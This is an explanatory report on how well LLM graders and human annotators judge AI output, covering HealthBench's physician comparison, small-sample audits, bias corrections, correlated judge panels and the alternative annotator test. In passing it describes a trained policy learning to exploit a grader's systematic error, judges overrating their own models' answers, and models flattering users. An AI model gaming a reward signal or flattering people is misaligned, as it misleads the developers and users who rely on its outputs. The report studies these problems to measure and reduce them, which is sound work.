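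Human reviewers can spot some AI writing. Two researchers read the responses to Xu and Malkin's survey without relying on the paste records, and 80% of the people they suspected had also been flagged by those records or by their own admissions. However, the researchers accepted 11 people who had been flagged in these ways and suspected six who hadn't. No one knows which of these 17 people used AI.

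Reviewers have far less evidence of AI use when the annotation is a score or a choice between two answers, because neither contains wording that could look suspicious. Sehgal and colleagues found that 53% of AI-assisted submissions included choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers. Prolific's optional AI detector covers only open-ended questions. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, almost exactly the same share as for the others. Where the instructions clearly banned AI, they approved all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision. The researchers may not have been looking for AI, so these approvals don't show that a determined reviewer would have missed it.

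Timing checks catch people who click through without reading, but AI users aren't necessarily fast. Suspected users in Xu and Malkin's survey took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for the others, although the difference could be due to chance. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in longer submissions, perhaps because these give people more opportunities to consult a chatbot.

Recording copy and paste can reveal more than timing alone, though it misses raters who read an answer from a phone and retype it. Blocking paste has drawbacks too. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of responses were of poor quality, such as a bare "yes" to an open question. Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each worker across many projects. In their data, removing the 21 heaviest users would have cut the rate of AI-assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%.

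Honest raters who like flattery can pass all of these checks, because they read carefully, write their own comments and often agree with one another. A developer therefore has to test the model for flattery separately, for example by asking the same question while posing as users with different opinions. If the model recommends 30 minutes to a cook who suggests 30 and 12 minutes to one who suggests 12 for the same recipe, its answer depends on the cook's suggestion rather than on the recipe.

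## HealthBench's automatic grader compared with physicians

Experts can save time by writing down what a good answer needs and having a language model check each answer against the list. OpenAI divided the work this way in HealthBench, a test of health advice that it released in May 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries worked with the company on 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages. The physicians helped write 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets each criterion.

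Physicians could hardly repeat 48,562 judgements for every new model. Making that many with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a recent Google model, would cost about $40 at the price given in *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026).

Hisada and colleagues, who adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan, describe the grader's prompt. The grader receives the conversation, the response and a single criterion with its points (from −10 to 10), then returns a short explanation and a yes or no. If a criterion has several parts, the response must satisfy all of them, but it doesn't need to include every example listed after "such as". *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) uses criteria from HealthBench, and about 30% of them describe something a response should avoid. For these, "met" means that the response made the mistake.

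OpenAI scores each conversation the same way as the rice answer at the start of the report. It adds up the points for all the criteria met and divides by the sum of the positive points available.

Suppose a user twisted an ankle yesterday, can't put weight on it, and asks how long to ice it. A model explains how to use ice, recommends an X-ray, and suggests walking on the ankle so that it doesn't stiffen.

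| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends an examination for a possible fracture | 8 | Yes | 8 |
| Explains how to apply ice safely | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Asks about numbness in the foot | 3 | No | 0 |
| Encourages walking on the ankle before an examination | −7 | Yes | −7 |

The response gets (8 + 5 − 7) / (8 + 5 + 3) = 0.375. If the grader overlooked the advice to walk, the score would be 13/16, or 0.81, so a single grading error can more than double the score. A model's overall score is the average over all conversations, and a negative average is set to zero.

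### How OpenAI tested the grader

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as a grader on 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, such as whether a response refers an emergency appropriately. Physicians marked each criterion "met" or "not met" for the responses they judged. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) counts 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one response paired with one criterion. Between two and five physicians judged each case, and 94.1% of cases had exactly two.

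GPT-4.1 judged the same cases, and OpenAI compared its verdict with each physician's label. OpenAI also scored each physician against the others who judged the same case, which shows how well people do on this test.

The measure was macro F1, which gives equal weight to the two possible labels. For each label, F1 is:

F1 = 2 × cases where both chose this label ÷ (2 × cases where both chose this label + cases where they disagreed)

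Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". (The F1 in ProcessBench combines two accuracies instead, so the scores aren't comparable.)

Physicians marked 77.0% of the criteria as met, so plain accuracy is misleading. The table compares three hypothetical graders on 100 labels, 77 "met" and 23 "not met".

| Grader | "Met" labels matched | "Not met" labels matched | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
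|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks everything as met | 77 | 0 | 77% | 0.44 |
| Marks 77% as met at random | About 59 | About 5 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Makes ten mistakes in each direction | 67 | 13 | 80% | 0.72 |

The first grader never finds a fault, but its accuracy is only three points below the third grader's. Their macro F1 scores differ much more. The third grader's F1 is 134/154 = 0.87 for "met" and 26/46 = 0.57 for "not met", so its macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.72.

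OpenAI reported a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. Random guessing gives about 0.5, as *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) notes, so the useful range is roughly 0.5 to 1. When two annotators mark the same share of responses as meeting a criterion, Cohen's kappa equals 2 × macro F1 − 1. On that assumption, 0.709 corresponds to a fairly low kappa of about 0.42.

Physicians scored no higher than the grader when their judgments were compared with those of other physicians. Agnoli and colleagues reran the test on 3,000 randomly chosen cases and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for the physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, used Gemma-4-31B as the grader on the full set. Gemma scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

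Agreement also varied across HealthBench's themes, which include emergencies, missing information and medical uncertainty. The physicians' macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 by theme. OpenAI reported agreement of 55% to 75% both among physicians and between physicians and the grader. These percentages are probably macro F1 scores, because physicians gave conflicting labels in only 19–30% of cases in each of seven groups that Borgohain and Mariathas examined.

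### What "as good as a physician" means

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that this disagreement caps the score a grader can reach, and that 0.709 mostly reflects the cap rather than a weakness in GPT-4.1. Disagreement does impose a cap, because when two physicians give opposite labels, a grader can match only one of them. Even a grader that matched every unanimous pair could match at most 77.5% + 11.25%, or about 89%, of the labels. GPT-4.1's score corresponds to about 79%, assuming it also marked 77% of cases as met.

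Whether a better grader could close that gap depends on why physicians disagree. Suppose every case has a clear answer, but each physician gets it wrong 13% of the time. Two physicians would then disagree on about 23% of cases, and a grader that was always right would match 87% of labels. If instead 45% of cases are toss-ups and the rest are obvious, physicians would disagree just as often. But even the best grader would then match only about 78% of labels on average, and GPT-4.1 would already be at that limit. Most cases were judged by only two physicians, which is too few to tell these possibilities apart. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how often physicians would contradict themselves.

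A grader that equals physicians on this test may therefore have a lot of room to improve, or almost none. The standard for passing also varies. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) accepts a grader if its macro F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the margin of error around its macro F1 includes the physicians' average. A small sample widens the margin of error, which makes the second condition easier to meet.

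Borgohain and Mariathas also divided the variation in the labels among its sources. The physician accounted for only 2.4%, which means few were consistently stricter or more lenient than the rest. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so better screening of physicians would probably not help much. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, since responses meet some criteria more often than others. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or chance.

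The remaining 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between good and bad responses that both physicians recognised, because the statistical model has no term for the individual response. Two physicians judging the same case disagreed about 22% of the time, which implies that differences between physicians on the same case still make up roughly three fifths of all the variation in the labels.

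Missing information explains some of the disagreement. Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, and Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 of these cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

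Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. True medical uncertainty left the odds about the same, although the margin of error allows an increase of up to 25%. If the user with the twisted ankle hadn't mentioned being unable to put weight on it, one physician might accept general advice about ice while another would expect the model to ask about this. When medicine has no firm answer, physicians can still agree that a response should include this uncertainty.

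Clearer conversations would therefore remove some disagreement, but probably not most of it, because the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict the contested cases from features such as the length of the response and the wording of the criterion. Given one contested case and one unanimous one, their best model of this kind would pick out the contested one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So a developer can't easily find the contested cases in advance and send only those to a larger panel.

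### Equal agreement, different mistakes

A grader that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with one another may still make different mistakes. For example, a physician and a grader might each mislabel 10 of 100 cases, but the physician's mistakes are scattered, while the grader's all come from treating any mention of a doctor as an emergency referral. Their macro F1 could be the same, but the grader's systematic error would favour models that mention doctors, and a policy trained with the scores as a reward would learn to mention them.

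*MeditronFO* provides evidence that graders with similar agreement can score the same model very differently. The project had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, answer the HealthBench conversations, then used two other models to grade the answers. OpenAI had published scores for gpt-oss-120b using GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Grader | All conversations | Hard conversations | 34 shared criteria |
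|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, on answers from OpenAI's own run | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma's macro F1 against physicians is about 0.01 below GPT-4.1's, yet it gave gpt-oss-120b nearly 7 points more than GPT-4.1 did on the full benchmark and 6 points less on the shared criteria. Differences between the two sets of answers probably explain little of this, because the scores Gemma gave on the full and hard sets were also higher than OpenAI's scores for the same model with more reasoning. Gemma and Qwen graded identical answers and still differed by 9.4 points on the full benchmark.

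The Qwen scores show that OpenAI's comparison with physicians, which covered only the 34 shared criteria, is weak evidence about how accurately GPT-4.1 applies the others. On the shared criteria, Qwen's score is within a point of GPT-4.1's, but on the full benchmark it is 16 points higher. Most of the full benchmark's criteria were written for one conversation each, and such criteria make up 85% of those in Agnoli and colleagues' sample.

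A grader can also favour particular models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that some judges overrate their own responses on HealthBench, especially on criteria with negative points. Llama models showed no strong self-preference. Averaging over responses from many models could hide this bias, but the bias would still distort a comparison between the judge's own model and a competitor.

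A model and a clinician may reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models whether medical answers left out anything important. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission in only 24.6% of cases and entirely different omissions in 30.2%. In one case about weightlifting during pregnancy, the clinician flagged the lack of a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

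DeLucia and colleagues tested models other than GPT-4.1, mostly with general scales for completeness, and used GPT-5 Mini to compare the reasons, so these figures don't measure GPT-4.1's performance as HealthBench's grader. For the HealthBench part of their data, GPT-4.1 produced the "clinician" verdicts by applying the physicians' criteria. HealthBench also avoids much of the problem by naming each omission in advance. If a criterion is about falling weights, the grader can't substitute a concern about pre-eclampsia. This is a good reason to have experts write the criteria even if a model applies them.

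### Other graders and other tasks

OpenAI validated GPT-4.1 as a grader with a particular prompt, on chatbot responses and 34 criteria. Other users often change at least one of these. The UK AI Security Institute publishes its own version of the benchmark in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests. In March 2026, the documentation, Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, listed GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model than GPT-4.1, as the default grader. The developers had tried three graders on the physicians' labels, found no statistically significant difference, and kept GPT-4o mini although they considered it outdated. Their version of the validation compares a grader with the majority of physicians, which gives no clear answer when two physicians disagree.

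Some of the resulting scores are close to OpenAI's, and others differ widely. GPT-4o scored 0.32 in both versions. On the hard conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored 0.205 with the Institute's version and 0.02 in OpenAI's paper. The grader may not explain the whole gap, because the Institute used only 250 conversations for that comparison and other settings may have differed. Still, a HealthBench score is hard to interpret without knowing which grader produced it.

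Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 with the same prompt to grade a different kind of text. They entered HealthBench questions as Google searches and graded 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that appeared above the results. They also successfully reran OpenAI's test, but on the original chatbot responses. It is reasonable to assume that the grader is accurate on the search summaries, but no physician checked its verdicts on them.

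Hisada and colleagues collected new physician labels for 997 judgements on Japanese responses. They tested nine grader configurations against final labels, which were settled after a review of the disagreements. Macro F1 ranged from 0.795 for GPT-6.1-Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning mode off. The physicians scored lower, at 0.756, but they were compared with each other's first opinions, which favours the graders. Against the final labels, the two physicians on each case scored 0.858 and 0.898, though they had an advantage there because the final labels came largely from their own.

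The result also changed with a different set of labels. On 52 conversations also used in OpenAI's original validation, graders working in English scored 0.667–0.674 against the original physicians, who scored 0.728 against one another. Whether a grader looks better or worse than physicians can therefore depend on the cases and on how researchers build the reference labels, although this sample is small.

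OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional alongside a version of ChatGPT for medical staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the benchmark as 525 conversations with clinicians, each with its own physician-written rubric, and a score adjusted for response length. Adjusting for length can change a conclusion. In the *MeditronFO* project, further training raised one model's score on the original HealthBench by 3.5 points, but after a correction for its longer answers, the score fell by 3.3 points. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* includes HealthBench Professional in its tests of 2026 models. In September 2026, OpenAI added a benchmark for mental health, developed with more than 80 licensed experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). GPT-4.1's results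 on the 34 criteria from 2025 don't necessarily apply to either new benchmark.

### Mistakes in the physicians' criteria

Physicians can also write bad criteria, and checking the grader won't reveal them because it only tests judgments of whether a response meets a criterion. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from HealthBench's original criteria. One criterion deducted 8 points for telling a user what to do as emergency services arrive, which is good advice. Another gave 10 points to a response that "incorrectly states" that a herbal mix can't definitely cure migraines, although that statement is correct.

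Some conflicts probably arose because OpenAI combined lists from several physicians. In a conversation about postpartum depression, one criterion gave 7 points for suggesting that the user split or skip a dose of an antidepressant if tiredness built up. Another took away 10 points for recommending such a change without first advising the user to consult a psychiatrist. The same advice could meet both criteria, so even a grader that applied them perfectly would give a muddled score.

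A criterion can also be right in one country and wrong in another. In a conversation about chest pain, a translated criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 responses written for Japan met it. Forty-eight of the same responses met it after physicians changed the number to Japan's 119.

The grader misses other mistakes because no criterion mentions them. In an experiment described in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers inserted medical errors into responses to 500 HealthBench questions. The existing rubrics missed errors that the rubric writers hadn't anticipated. Adding criteria for those errors helped, but the new criteria also flagged some of the original responses, which makes the improvement hard to measure.

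## Auditing a grader with a small human-labelled sample

OpenAI tested its HealthBench grader on more than 60,000 physician judgements. Most projects have a few hundred human labels at best, and need those labels both to improve the grader and to measure how good it is.

### Tuning on 540 texts, testing on 108

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues at Charles University in Prague carried out an audit of this size in September 2026 for *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. To test whether models are less faithful to facts that contradict what they have learned, they had nine language models turn short lists of facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. Some facts were true, some invented, and some altered, such as a date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, which was fought in 1620. The models wrote 102,492 texts, too many to score by hand, so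 an LLM judge scored each one from 1 to 5 for faithfulness.

Most of the texts were nearly perfect, so a random sample would have contained few mistakes. The researchers therefore ran a first judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, and picked 540 texts spread across its scores, the four languages, the kinds of fact and the model sizes. Four of the researchers labelled these texts without seeing the judge's scores or the names of the models. They then revised the judge's prompt several times to bring DeepSeek's scores closer to their own. After freezing the prompt, they labelled 108 new texts, chosen the same way, and compared five judges on both sets.

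| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 tuning texts | Weighted kappa, 108 held-out texts | Same score as people, tuning | Same score as people, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
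| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

Weighted kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between 5 and 1 counts 16 times as much as one between 5 and 4. Claude Opus 5 had the highest kappa on both sets but was too expensive for the full collection, so the researchers chose Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

The held-out set is needed because tuning can fit a prompt to chance features of one sample. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, and each has a true agreement rate with people of 65%. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 69% on 540 texts by luck, then about 65% on new texts. Using the test set to make choices causes the same problem. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, tuned small judges on 9,615 human-rated chatbot replies and tested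 them on 1,941 others. But they tuned each judge from two starting points and reported whichever version did better on the test set, so their best results are probably slightly too high.

Kochelka and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's fall in kappa to overfitting. That is plausible, since they had tuned the prompt on DeepSeek, but 108 texts are a small sample. Kimi's 71.3% has a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way, and halving that margin would take four times as many labels. DeepSeek's exact agreement fell by less than 7 points between the two sets, which could be chance. The held-out set clearly shows that DeepSeek was worse than the other judges, but it is too small to rank the other four.

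The human labels have limits too. Each text has only one final label, so we can't tell how often a second careful annotator would have agreed with it. None of the annotators spoke Upper Sorbian, so they relied on its similarity to Czech and Slovak. The percentages also come from a sample that the researchers filled with difficult texts. In the full collection, both Kimi and DeepSeek gave 70% of texts a score of 5.

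Both judges were too strict on fluency. On average, Kimi scored texts half a point lower than people did, and DeepSeek scored them 0.72 points lower. A constant shift would cancel out in a comparison of two models, but the strictness varied by language, so small differences in fluency scores between languages mean little.

A similar problem affected the main result. Kimi scored texts based on altered facts 0.049 points lower for faithfulness than texts based on true ones, and DeepSeek scored them 0.177 points lower. But on the human-labelled texts, Kimi's scores were 0.35 points too high when the facts were true and only 0.16 points too high when they were altered. That 0.19-point difference in bias is about four times the 0.049-point effect Kimi found. Kochelka and colleagues conclude that the effect is small and that they can't separate it cleanly from the judge's bias. If they had used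 only DeepSeek, they would have reported a clear effect, and its overall agreement on the tuning texts would not have revealed the problem. An audit should therefore compare the grader with people separately for each group being compared.

### Correcting a grader's average

The same kind of sample can correct a grader's average. In the 200-response table at the start of the report, the grader passes 142 responses (71%) and people pass 124 (62%), a difference of 9 points. If those 200 were a random sample from 10,000 responses, and the grader passed 70% of the 10,000, the simplest correction would give 70 − 9 = 61%.

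Another correction uses the grader's error rates. If θ is the true share of good responses, the grader passes some good responses and some bad ones:

share passed = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

Here TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for θ:

θ = (share passed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.70 − 0.395) / (0.903 − 0.395) = about 0.60

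The formula comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen introduced it in 1978 to correct the results of an imperfect test when estimating how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges, together with a confidence interval.

The corrections give similar answers here but depend on different assumptions. Subtracting 9 points works only if the 10,000 responses contain about the same mix of good and bad as the sample. On the harder prompts in the first section, where only 20% of responses were good, the grader would pass about half. Subtracting 9 points would then give 41%, while using the error rates would give the correct 20%, if those rates stayed the same on harder prompts.

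Neither correction adds much precision. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance.

| Estimate | Share of good responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | 62% | 0.034 |
| Grader's average plus the human-minus-grader difference | 61% | 0.032 |
| Grader's average corrected by its error rates | 60% | 0.055 |

Ten thousand automatic labels improve the first estimate only about as much as 30 more human labels would, because the grader disagrees with people on 42 of the 200 human-labelled responses and the resulting bias has to be estimated from those 200. A grader with a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.05 would reduce the standard error to about 0.017.

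The error-rate correction does worse than ignoring the grader. It divides by the grader's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which is 0.51 here, so it roughly doubles any error in the estimated rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows with the inverse square of this gap. The correction is safer with an accurate grader. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, applies it to 65,704 pairs of review items that a language model had classified as similar or not. On 164 human-labelled pairs, the model's true positive rate was 0.87 and its false positive rate 0.03. The study also resamples both the papers and the error rates 10,000 times, so its confidence intervals include the uncertainty in both.

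Corrected averages can still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose 60% of model A's responses are good and 55% of model B's are. The grader passes 90% of the good responses from both models, but it passes 50% of B's bad responses and 39% of A's because B writes more confidently. It will pass about 70% of A's responses and 72% of B's. If the developer measured the error rates only on A and uses them to correct both averages, the results are 60% for A and 65% for B.

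Correcting the average, even perfectly, doesn't change the individual labels. In the sample, 30 of the 142 responses that the grader passed are bad. If the same proportion holds for the 7,000 responses it passes out of 10,000, about 1,480 bad ones will enter the finetuning data.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) proposes estimating the true average and the judge's error rates together, while keeping each error rate within a 75% interval calculated from the human-labelled sample. For the grader in the table, this would keep the false positive rate between about 0.33 and 0.46. (The paper counts a failure as a positive, so its false positive and false negative rates are swapped relative to those here.) The true rate will sometimes fall outside such a narrow interval, which biases the estimate, but the interval also helps keep the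 estimate from being far off when labels are scarce. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. Estimating separately for responses on which the judge was more or less confident lowered it by up to 30%.

In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) tested how much a poor automatic judge can improve an estimate based on 200 human labels. They were evaluating systems that search for documents before answering a question. A system behaved correctly if it answered correctly when the search had found the necessary documents and declined to answer when it hadn't. The judge, GPT-4o mini, passed 88% of right answers from one of the models but also 43% of wrong ones. Adding 5,000 of its annotations narrowed the 95% interval for correct behaviour only from 0.094 to 0.080, and the average error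 hardly changed. This is close to what the calculation above would suggest. A more accurate judge would help more, so the result is a reason for caution about judges with many false positives, not all judges.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often try to reduce a judge's errors by taking a vote among several models. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, the vote contains about as much information as this number of independent judges:

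effective judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five judges with a pairwise correlation *r* of 0.5 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/*r*, which is 2.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote matched the people's majority on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge matched it on 71.8%. In a simulation where judges had the same error rates but voted independently, the panel reached about 94%. Across four datasets, more sophisticated ways of combining the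 votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one.

When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, so a developer who keeps only unanimous labels would keep some wrong ones, and more votes from the same models wouldn't find them. Some items were ambiguous, so some of the "wrong" verdicts may just be less popular readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent judges.

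Kohli found that judges from the same developer were only slightly more alike than judges from different developers, and that each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from two developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on product data, found a larger difference, with a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Its panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, yet it still beat every individual judge. Kohli's best judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset, but finding the best judge takes human labels, so a panel may still be sensible for a developer who has none.

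Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings. *RoPoLL* (2026) estimates that even an unlimited panel would be worth only 1.4 to 2 independent judges. This estimate is probably too pessimistic because it uses the correlation between the judges' scores rather than between their errors, and accurate judges give similar scores because they are all correct.

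People can also share a bias with the models, which complicates quality control. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, described a case in which two reviewers pass a preference label that wrongly favours the longer of two answers, because they also like long answers. Suppose the label had a 70% chance of being right, and reviewers normally pass 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. If two reviewers independently passed the label, the chance would rise to about 95%. If the shared bias makes reviewers pass 90% of wrong labels too, the chance stays at 70%, however many reviewers pass it.

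JABER tracks two explanations for a pass together, that the label is right and that the reviewers share a bias. It then decides whether to accept the label, request another review, get a fresh label or send the case to an arbitrator. In tests where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, it reduced the combined cost of checks and errors by a modest 4.65% on average, compared with a method that tracked the two explanations separately. The proof that JABER chooses the best action assumes that the developer already knows how reviewers behave with and without the bias. In practice, a fresh label from someone who hasn't seen the old one can be more useful than another review.

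### Judges that prefer their own answers

The self-preference that some judges showed on HealthBench is hard to measure because a strong model's own answers may really be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controls for this in medicine by comparing how a judge ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank it. Every judge placed its own answer higher than the others did. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect, and revealing which model had written each answer changed it by only about 8%, so hiding the names does little to reduce self-preference.

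The outside judges can be wrong too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, using questions that the judge itself answered wrongly. The test measures how often the judge prefers its own wrong answer, then how often it prefers a wrong answer from an equally capable model put in its place. If the judge picks its own wrong answer 60% of the time and the other model's 55% of the time, only 5 points are self-preference, and the rest is ordinary error on hard questions.

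Judges may also prefer answers from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies judges that never see their own answers and checks whether a preference for their model family shrinks after controlling for the probability each judge assigns to the text. The cause matters less for training, because a policy from the judge's own family would get undeserved reward either way.

A human-labelled sample can reveal this bias if it includes enough responses from each model. The developer compares the judge's scores with human scores separately for each model. The 108 held-out texts in the Prague audit came from nine models, an average of 12 per model. A pass rate estimated from 12 responses can be off by nearly 30 percentage points.

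### When a grader can replace a person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives a yes-or-no decision on whether a grader is good enough, which an agreement figure alone does not. It tests whether the grader represents a group of people as well as one of the group's own members does. The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items, so it can't be used on most of the HealthBench validation data, where most cases have labels from only two physicians.

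The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the grader agree with the remaining people. Suppose Ana and Ben pass a response, Carla fails it, and the grader passes it. With Carla left out, the grader does better because it agrees with both Ana and Ben, while Carla agrees with neither. With Ana left out, the grader and Ana each agree with Ben but not with Carla, so they tie, which counts in favour of both.

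For each person, the test then compares the share of items on which the grader did at least as well as that person with the share on which the person did at least as well as the grader. Because people cost more, the test subtracts a penalty from the person's share, for example 0.1 for simple tasks. The grader beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's reduced share, after a correction for testing several people. The grader's winning rate is the proportion of people it beats, and it passes if that rate is 0.5 or more.

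Suppose the grader does better than Ana on 10 of 100 items, worse on 10 and equally well on 80. Each then does at least as well as the other on 90% of items. The grader wins because its 90% is significantly above 80%, which is ten points below Ana's share. If it did better on 8 items and worse on 12, its share would be 88% and Ana's 92%. It wouldn't win, because its lead over 82% could be chance. With only 50 items, the grader would narrowly fail even if both shares were 90%.

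*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) used the test with three graduate students and 120 questions. Its judge had a winning rate of 0.67, meaning it beat two of the three students. With so few people, one result can decide whether a grader passes. Calderon and colleagues found that at least one language model passed on nine of their ten datasets, but they tried six models and several prompts on each, so some of the passes may have been due to chance.

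Whether a grader passes also depends on the people it is compared with. It can match a careless group more easily than a careful one, and it can pass while making a systematic error that the group shares. In *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026) ran the test on 100 comments on student essays, then used another 400 to check whether the model's labels led to the same conclusions as human labels. Gemini 2.0 Flash passed both checks, with a kappa of 0.78. The second check would have caught the problem with DeepSeek in Prague, where the overall agreement looked tolerable but the conclusion changed.

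### Checking only what the grader flags

Having people review only the faults that a grader reports saves time, but it misses the faults that the grader overlooks. In the 200-response table, a person who checked only the 58 responses that the grader failed would find that 46 deserved to fail, but would miss the 30 bad responses that the grader passed.

For *Counsel*, a dataset from June 2026, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues used language models as judges to look for errors in the work of AI agents, which were handling customer requests or analysing data. Three professional data scientists then reviewed the flagged steps and agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.78). Their review was limited by design to runs in which a judge had flagged something, because a single run took 20 to 30 minutes to review.

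| Judge | Right place, right reason | Right place, poor reason | Should not have flagged | Share in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 250 | 112 | 68 | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 157 | 109 | 187 | 59% |
| Qwen3-235B | 148 | 68 | 32 | 87% |

GPT-OSS with high effort placed 362 flags correctly, compared with 216 for Qwen3, although Qwen3 ranks best in the last column. The judges examined the same runs, so Qwen3 missed many errors that GPT-OSS found. The table doesn't show how many errors all three judges missed, which could be 50 or 5,000. Pisupati and colleagues say that the data measure the accuracy of the flags, not the share of errors found. They also found no significant self-preference within model families, but that result is based on how often judges flagged each agent's steps.

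People could check a small random sample of unflagged steps to estimate how many contain errors. If they checked 100 and found errors in five, the estimate for all unflagged steps would be about 5%. If they found none, the rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### Testing graders without human labels

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (December 2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues argued that human labels are too expensive and too inconsistent to be the standard for judges. Their test, SAGE, checks a judge's verdicts for contradictions. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong. The test has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers to a question in both orders. One measure is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. The other is the smallest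 number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

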